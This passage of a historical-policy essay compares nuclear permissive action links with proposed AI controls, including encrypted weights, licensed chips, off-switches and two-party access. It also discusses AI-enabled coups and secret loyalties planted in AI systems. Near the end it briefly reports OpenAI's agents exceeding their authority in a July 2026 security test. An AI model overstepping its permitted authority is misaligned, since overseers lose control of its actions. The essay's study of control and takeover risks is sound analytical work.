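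On 1 December 1964, William Howard briefed a panel that President Lyndon Johnson had set up to study the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Briefing to the Gilpatric Committee* (Howard, 1964), he reported on the progress of the locks and on a two-team process for managing the codes. He said the locks were supposed to prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a weapon except under emergency war orders or at the direction of "competent authority".

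Requiring two teams makes sense as a safeguard against one American, or a small group of Americans, misusing the codes, so by late 1964 the procedures included a check on the code handlers themselves. But "competent authority" could have meant the president, SACEUR or a commander with advance permission, and a two-team rule would not stop a senior officer whom both teams were supposed to obey.

### Papers that could settle the question

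The Kennedy Library's folder on NSAM 160 runs from May 1962 to October 1963. The most useful papers to find there would be a staff recommendation for option V, or comments from the Pentagon and the State Department on Wiesner's five programs. Bundy, Taylor and Bundy's deputy, Carl Kaysen, all received copies of the directive, so their files might also explain it. A note about German or Italian reactions would strengthen the case that Kennedy wanted to spare the allies, and one about battalion commanders or carriers would strengthen the case that he wanted to restrain Americans.

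The committee's own files may be almost as useful. On the afternoon of 18 September 1962, after Lemnitzer left, members planned to question the Defense Department, the State Department and the AEC about what Holifield called the "Prescribed Action Link". (His use of the phrase confirms that the name Stevens later gave was current in 1962.) The committee had complained that morning about locks on American ships, so someone very probably asked the witnesses to justify them. The full text of the committee's second letter to Kennedy, with the correct date, would show how early it knew that the program would include American forces.

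McNamara's first installation schedule, together with whatever Rusk told him about the political problems, would show whether American and allied units at the same base were to get locks at the same time. The procedures for handling the codes would matter even more. If American battalions in Germany received sealed codes to keep in their own safes, it would be hard to argue that Kennedy bought their locks to restrain them. If Norstad's headquarters or the White House kept the codes, the locks would have removed those battalions' physical ability to start a nuclear war on their own.

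## Whose unilateral action AI safeguards are meant to prevent

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite the permissive link as a precedent, but they focus on an episode outside the dispute over NATO's bombs. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the United States shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. If that date is right, the sharing came soon after Sandia converted its first warheads in September 1962. In their account, both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. They suggest that a state might likewise share a technique that reliably kept an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval.

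Safeguards given to a rival would, by implication, restrain the rival's own people. In 1962 that meant a Soviet officer, and today it might mean a careless team in a Chinese laboratory.

RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the same precedent more warily. Earlier contact between experts had helped the United States cooperate with Moscow, and the lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that helping Pakistan improve its control over launch would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which could raise the overall risk. RAND sees a similar danger in making Chinese AI more controllable, because China might then trust it with more dangerous military work. RAND prefers discussions of risk management and incident reporting.

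The Joint Chiefs had complained that locks would reduce readiness, while the Pakistan argument is that locks would increase it. Kennedy's conduct gives that argument some support, since he let shipments of warheads to the allies resume once plans for the locks were under way.

The phrase "Permissive Action Links for AI" appears in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works. Hatz takes it from a 2024 paper by Jeffrey Ding, who studied American nuclear safety cooperation with Moscow and Beijing to judge whether rivals could share such devices. He found that sharing more complex technologies requires more trust, because each side has to reveal more of what it wants to hide.

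*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a 2021 publication by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal advisory body, recommends standard ways to stop unauthorized users from operating sophisticated autonomous weapons. The full chapter adds that the United States might share such features with Russia and China. The owner's armed forces would presumably decide who is authorized, so these features would stop a thief but not the owner's commanders.

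### A state or thief with the weights

Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies them and has enough specialized chips can run the model. The developer still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft, whereas a bomb taken from a German runway would have been missing.

Wiesner put seizure by a foreign power last among his four objectives and doubted that the hardware of 1962 could defeat it. AI security specialists have a similar doubt. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker mentions a debate about whether, and for how long, developers can keep a determined state from stealing a model.

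*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that encrypt a model's weights during training. Researchers could train and test the model, but nobody could run it outside an approved setting until an oversight body granted a key. A thief who copied the encrypted weights could not use them without that key. This is close to what Simmons meant by separating possession of a weapon from the ability to use it, though the comparison is an inference.

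*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a broader device, a second processor sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. It could let only certain other devices decrypt a model's weights, limit the computing used to train a model, or let people use a model only with particular safeguards in place.

Other proposals would lock the chip instead of the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a licence is a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. When the chip has done that much work, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another licence. If a licence covers thirty days of full use and a smuggler steals the chip after ten of them, he has twenty days of computing left.

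*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would spread the lock through the chip, in thousands of small circuits that each control an essential operation:

1. A circuit generates a number that it will use only once.
2. The chip sends the number to an authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authorizer sends back a licence.
4. The circuit allows its part of the chip to keep working for a limited time.

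The circuits stop working if new licences don't arrive. The design works this way because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

| Proposal | Who would hold the authorization | Whom it would leave free (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | An oversight body with the key | The oversight body, and anyone who misuses the model on approved chips |
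| Sealed second processor | Whoever sets the processor's rules | The rule-setters, and users who do harm within the rules |
| Renewable chip licence | A licence provider | The provider, and any operator it licenses |
| Off-switches throughout the chip | The authorizer that answers the chip's requests | The authorizer, and any owner it keeps approving |

Sandia's lock needed permission only once, whereas a licensed chip would need it repeatedly. The authorizer could change its mind, and the chip would also stop working if the authorizer stopped responding. Lemnitzer's warning that "we can be disarmed" could therefore apply to a navy or a hospital that depended on such chips, though this too is an inference.

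*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls a RAND report the fullest study of these mechanisms and notes that the report proposed them mainly to strengthen American export controls. The RAND report also considered using them to verify agreements between countries. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace of the computations its chips had run.

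A licence only for exported chips would resemble the lock Holifield wanted on weapons that foreigners might reach. A licence for every chip would be closer to Kennedy's directive, which also covered American forces. Neither comparison comes from the proposals.

Some writers worry less about theft than about a rival state's own project. Hatz describes a scheme by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Each power could attack the other's AI infrastructure, which might deter both from seeking dominance through superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence). Nobody would hold an authorization, and a state that could protect or hide its data centres would be free to go ahead.

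### An insider with access

An employee who works with a model's weights doesn't need to break in to steal them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that weights can leak even when a developer gives access only to a select group, such as researchers at particular institutions. It recommends basing each person's access on their role and using hardware to limit how fast data can leave a data centre.

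The speed limit works without anyone's approval. As an invented example, if the weights fill a trillion bytes and the connection carries a million bytes a second, copying them out takes nearly twelve days. That gives security staff time to notice, much as the Jupiter lock gave its guards a few hours. The speed limit would not stop someone with permission to change it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced stricter security for a new model in May 2025. The measures it listed included two-party authorization for access to the model's weights, meaning that one employee requests access and another must approve it. However, Anthropic's policy at the time did not require this level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders. The company may have changed these rules since.

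Like the split code of 1962, the rule would stop one person from acting alone but not two who agreed. It also works only if the second person knows when to refuse. A colleague who approves every request would add about as little protection as the translator who served as the second man at a German storage site, though this comparison is an inference.

Requiring a second approval protects the file but doesn't protect what employees know about making another one. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas about AI would leak even under security as strict as that at Los Alamos.

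### The developer's own leaders

The two employees who approve access to the weights work for the same chief executive. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, argues that the people most likely to use advanced AI to stage a coup are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the projects building the most capable AI, such as that chief executive. It adds that such a coup could occur even in an established democracy.

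Their argument starts from a restraint that exists today. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, as the summary of *AI-enabled coups* puts it, and those people can refuse. AI systems that outperformed top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could take over much of that work. The report describes three ways in which this could help someone seize power:

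- The AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders.
- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that others would find hard to detect.
- A few people could keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves.

The safeguards against theft do little to prevent this danger. A chief executive can use the company's best model for his own purposes without stealing anything. The weights stay in the building, the chips have valid licences, and he may be the person who appoints the approvers.

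Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several stakeholders. This would spread authorization among auditors and outsiders, but a leader could still act alone if he could dismiss the auditors or decide what the outsiders received.

In the nuclear case, the closest parallel to a private AI company is a Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) with advance permission to fire. This comparison is an inference, and it is imperfect because Washington could have withheld the codes from SACEUR, while a private company has no higher authority above it unless a government takes that role.

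### A head of government

A government that held the keys or issued the chip licences could restrain a company's leaders, but its head might then control the authorization. The documents about the locks offer little help with this danger, because they defined unauthorized use as use without an order from someone entitled to give one, and the president was entitled to give one.

Davidson treats the president or prime minister as a possible offender. The interview summary *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three threats: a military coup, a private group that builds its own AI-controlled forces, and an elected leader who uses AI to dismantle checks and balances. The elected leader takes office lawfully and might give every order through the proper channels, so a lock that opens on his order would not stop him.

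Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If one company supplied the army, the police and the tax office, a secret loyalty in its systems could affect all three at once. If each had a different supplier, the other two might still work as intended. But closer oversight gives the government more power over AI companies, and using several suppliers would not restrain a leader whom they all obeyed.

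The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) urged the Trump administration to protect the president from losing power to "an out-of-control AI or rival authority", partly by requiring an off-switch for all advanced AI. The institute was writing to the president's own staff, which may explain the wording. A switch held by the administration would restrain developers and their systems but not the president.

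An AI system can exceed its authority, as OpenAI's agents did during a security test in July 2026. An out-of-control AI has no counterpart among the actors of 1962, because a bomb could not act on its own.

People who agree that AI is dangerous can therefore disagree about who should hold the authorization. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes security hawks who fear what AI will do for the state's enemies, and others who find government control of it almost as appalling. A licence from a single national agency would suit the first group much better than the second.

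Wohlstetter's idea of a second "Go" code for the host country is closer to what Davidson and colleagues want, though the link is an inference. Chip licences could work the same way if they required approval from, say, a government agency, a court and an ally. No single leader could then authorize a system's use, but any one of the three could shut it down by refusing approval or being unreachable.
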